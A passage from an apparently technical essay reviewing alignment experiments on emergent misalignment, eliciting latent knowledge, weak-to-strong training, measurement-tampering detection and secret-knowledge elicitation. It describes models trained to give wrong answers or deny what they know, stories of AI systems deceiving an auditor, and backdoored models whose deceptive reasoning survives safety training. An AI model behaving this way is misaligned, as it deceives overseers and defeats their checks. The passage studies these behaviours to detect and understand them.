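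Penalising any change in the model's answers on other subjects worked. The penalty was the KL divergence from the original chat model. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With weaker penalties, the model sometimes seemed misaligned only on medical advice, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made.

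They then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three forms. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations at one layer. The other two were adapters, which change a layer's weights using a limited number of parameters. The measurements were similar in all three:

- **Norm.** The researchers scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and typically did so with a smaller norm.
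- **Noise.** They mixed random changes into each solution. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- **Removing the penalty.** They trained a narrow solution, switched off the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model went back to the broad solution.

The last result is the most useful for judging bit-counting arguments because it shows that ordinary training moved the model away from the narrow rule even after the model had learned it.

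But the two solutions did not fit the data equally well, so the result may not come from a preference for simplicity. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution has a higher loss because its test for medical questions sometimes fails. Suppose it misses one question in 100, and each miss adds 20 bits to the code length of the training answer. That adds 0.2 bits per question, or 1,200 bits over 6,000 examples. These bits count towards L(D|H), so the broad rule could get a better two-part score even if both rules had the same length. A commenter doubted this explanation because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Nobody in the exchange had measured how often the test fails.

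The choice of measure also matters. The broad solution needs a smaller parameter norm than the narrow one, but it changed the model's answers about twice as much, measured by KL divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions. Someone who used the starting model's probabilities as the prior, as the formula for reinforcement learning does, would have had a reason to expect the narrow solution.

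Later work supports parts of this picture and casts doubt on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better aligned on other questions. They found no strong examples. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the number of bits needed to specify a rule depends heavily on what the starting model already represents. A conditional length such as L(f | W) is meant to capture this dependence.

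*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as more brittle than earlier reports implied. A few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between misalignment and alignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and treats the reason for such broad generalisation as unresolved.

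### Reading the truth from a model that gives wrong answers

Christiano expected the human simulator to be shorter than the direct translator unless someone changed the training procedure. Experiments with language models can set up a small version of the choice between the two, although the imitation in these experiments is simpler than that of Christiano's human simulator.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one of their 12 datasets, the model judges whether a sum is right, and when the prompt contains Bob, it is trained to accept the sum only if the first digit is one too high. Fine-tuning eight base models on each dataset produced 96 "quirky" models.

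The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer, using only prompts with Alice's name. On these prompts, the truth and the model's answer are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to predict either what is true or what the model is about to say. The two differ on prompts with Bob's name.

Probes on the middle layers usually gave the true answer. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best kind scored 0.79 on average, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between a probe trained to follow Bob (0.53) and one trained on the truth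 (0.87).

In later layers, some probes followed the model's answer instead of the truth. Each probe is a weighted sum of activations, and a probe that reports the truth has as many weights as one that predicts the output, so counting parameters gives no reason to expect one over the other at any layer. The layers differ in which information is easy to read from them. Deep in the network, the model has already computed its answer, so predicting that answer takes little extra computation. This fits Hubinger's suggestion that the relevant description length is what remains to be specified once we have the world model.

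The probes' success doesn't show that a reporter trained on human labels to answer questions would become a direct translator. Mallen and colleagues looked for the truth inside models that kept giving Bob's wrong answers, and didn't test which rule such a reporter would learn. Their result is still encouraging for Christiano's wider aim of finding out what a model represents as true.

### Training on labels that contain mistakes

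Weak-to-strong training is closer to that choice. Researchers fine-tune a capable model on labels that contain errors, for instance labels from a weaker model, and see whether it reproduces the errors or gives the correct answers it is capable of. Mallen and colleagues mention concurrent work on this by Burns and colleagues, and report something similar in two of their own datasets. In one, the question is whether a city is the capital of its region, and Bob's rule is to say yes if it is the largest city there. The models were hard to fine-tune to follow this rule. A probe trained on Bob's labels still scored 0.89 against the correct labels, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on the correct labels themselves.

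Resisting mistaken labels in this way is some evidence that a model is biased towards the correct answer. At the 6.6 bits per label in the earlier example, a thousand mistaken labels give a simulator an advantage of 6,600 bits. If the model still answers correctly after fitting those labels as well as it can, its inductive bias must favour the correct answer by more than 6,600 bits. But training may have stopped before the model learned the mistakes, in which case the calculation gives no such minimum. Training longer on the same labels could help distinguish the two cases.

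Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the vault example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each item in one of their datasets is a short Python program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check whether the diamond seems to be there. Some programs remove the diamond and tamper with the measurements, for example by making the vault's printed description always mention a diamond.

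The training data have a trusted part, where the three measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where all three are sometimes wrong at once. In the trusted part, the rules "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the data equally well. The researchers expected simple fine-tuning on this part to work if the truth was easier to compute than the combined measurements and the untrusted cases weren't too different from the trusted ones. They tested this by checking whether the trained model scored real successes above faked ones.

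Training did not consistently favor either rule. On the vault programs, four techniques that were more elaborate than simple fine-tuning outperformed it. The second dataset contained stories written by GPT-4 about AI systems with a profit target, some of which planned to deceive an auditor. On these stories, some methods that used the trusted examples did worse than guessing, so they tended to score faked successes higher than real ones. In the third dataset, the task was to judge whether a computer program was correct or merely passed its tests. The simple methods did better than the elaborate ones on this task, but much worse than a model trained on the true answers.

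The most successful technique on the stories trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, which suggests that somebody had tampered with at least one of them. The probe could then detect signs of tampering in cases where all the measurements agreed. This technique uses information that the choice between two rules leaves out, and it is another way to change the outcome with data instead of relying on the inductive bias to favour the truth.

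### Planted errors and natural ones

All these experiments depend on researchers knowing the right answers, so the researchers plant the errors themselves. Planted errors could make the truth easier to recover than in a model that learned to imitate people by itself.

Half of the quirky models' fine-tuning, for example, rewarded correct answers, which favoured keeping the truth in an accessible form. To give Bob's answer about a sum, a model also has to work out the correct sum first. This can't fully explain the result, because the probes did at least as well on a dataset where Bob's rule only checks for words such as "not" and "never". On hard questions, the best kind of probe recovered 86 per cent of the gap there and 81 per cent for sums. But the model could still use the name in the prompt to tell when to apply the wrong rule. A simulator of a person would have to learn when that person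 makes mistakes, because the mistakes aren't labelled.

How much fine-tuning changes the model may also matter. Mallen and colleagues mostly used adapters, which restrict how the weights can change. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probes recovered 69 per cent of the gap on hard questions, compared with 76 per cent for adapters on the same set of models. The difference is modest, but it is a reason for caution about models that have had far more training on imitative answers.

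Roger and colleagues avoid one of these problems because they didn't fine-tune the truth into their models. But they introduced the tampering by hand, and they describe two of their datasets as very artificial or built on unrealistic inputs. Failed attempts at tampering in those two datasets also leave no strong evidence, although in practice they often would.

Newer work mostly improves the tools for finding hidden knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of locating and testing internal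 representations, and reports finding the relevant knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. These results are further evidence that a model can represent a fact and answer as if it didn't. None of these studies measures whether honest or imitative answering takes fewer bits. Also, a secret that researchers have just trained into a model may be unusually easy to find.

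The same doubt applies to planted deception. In Hubinger's backdoor experiments, larger models kept both a planted behaviour and the deceptive reasoning behind it through safety training. He argued that this is strong evidence that training won't simply remove deceptive reasoning. Alex Turner replied that reasoning that researchers train directly into a model may respond to training very differently from reasoning that arises as a means to some other goal. Hubinger agreed that the experiments didn't settle the matter but still thought they were the strongest evidence available.
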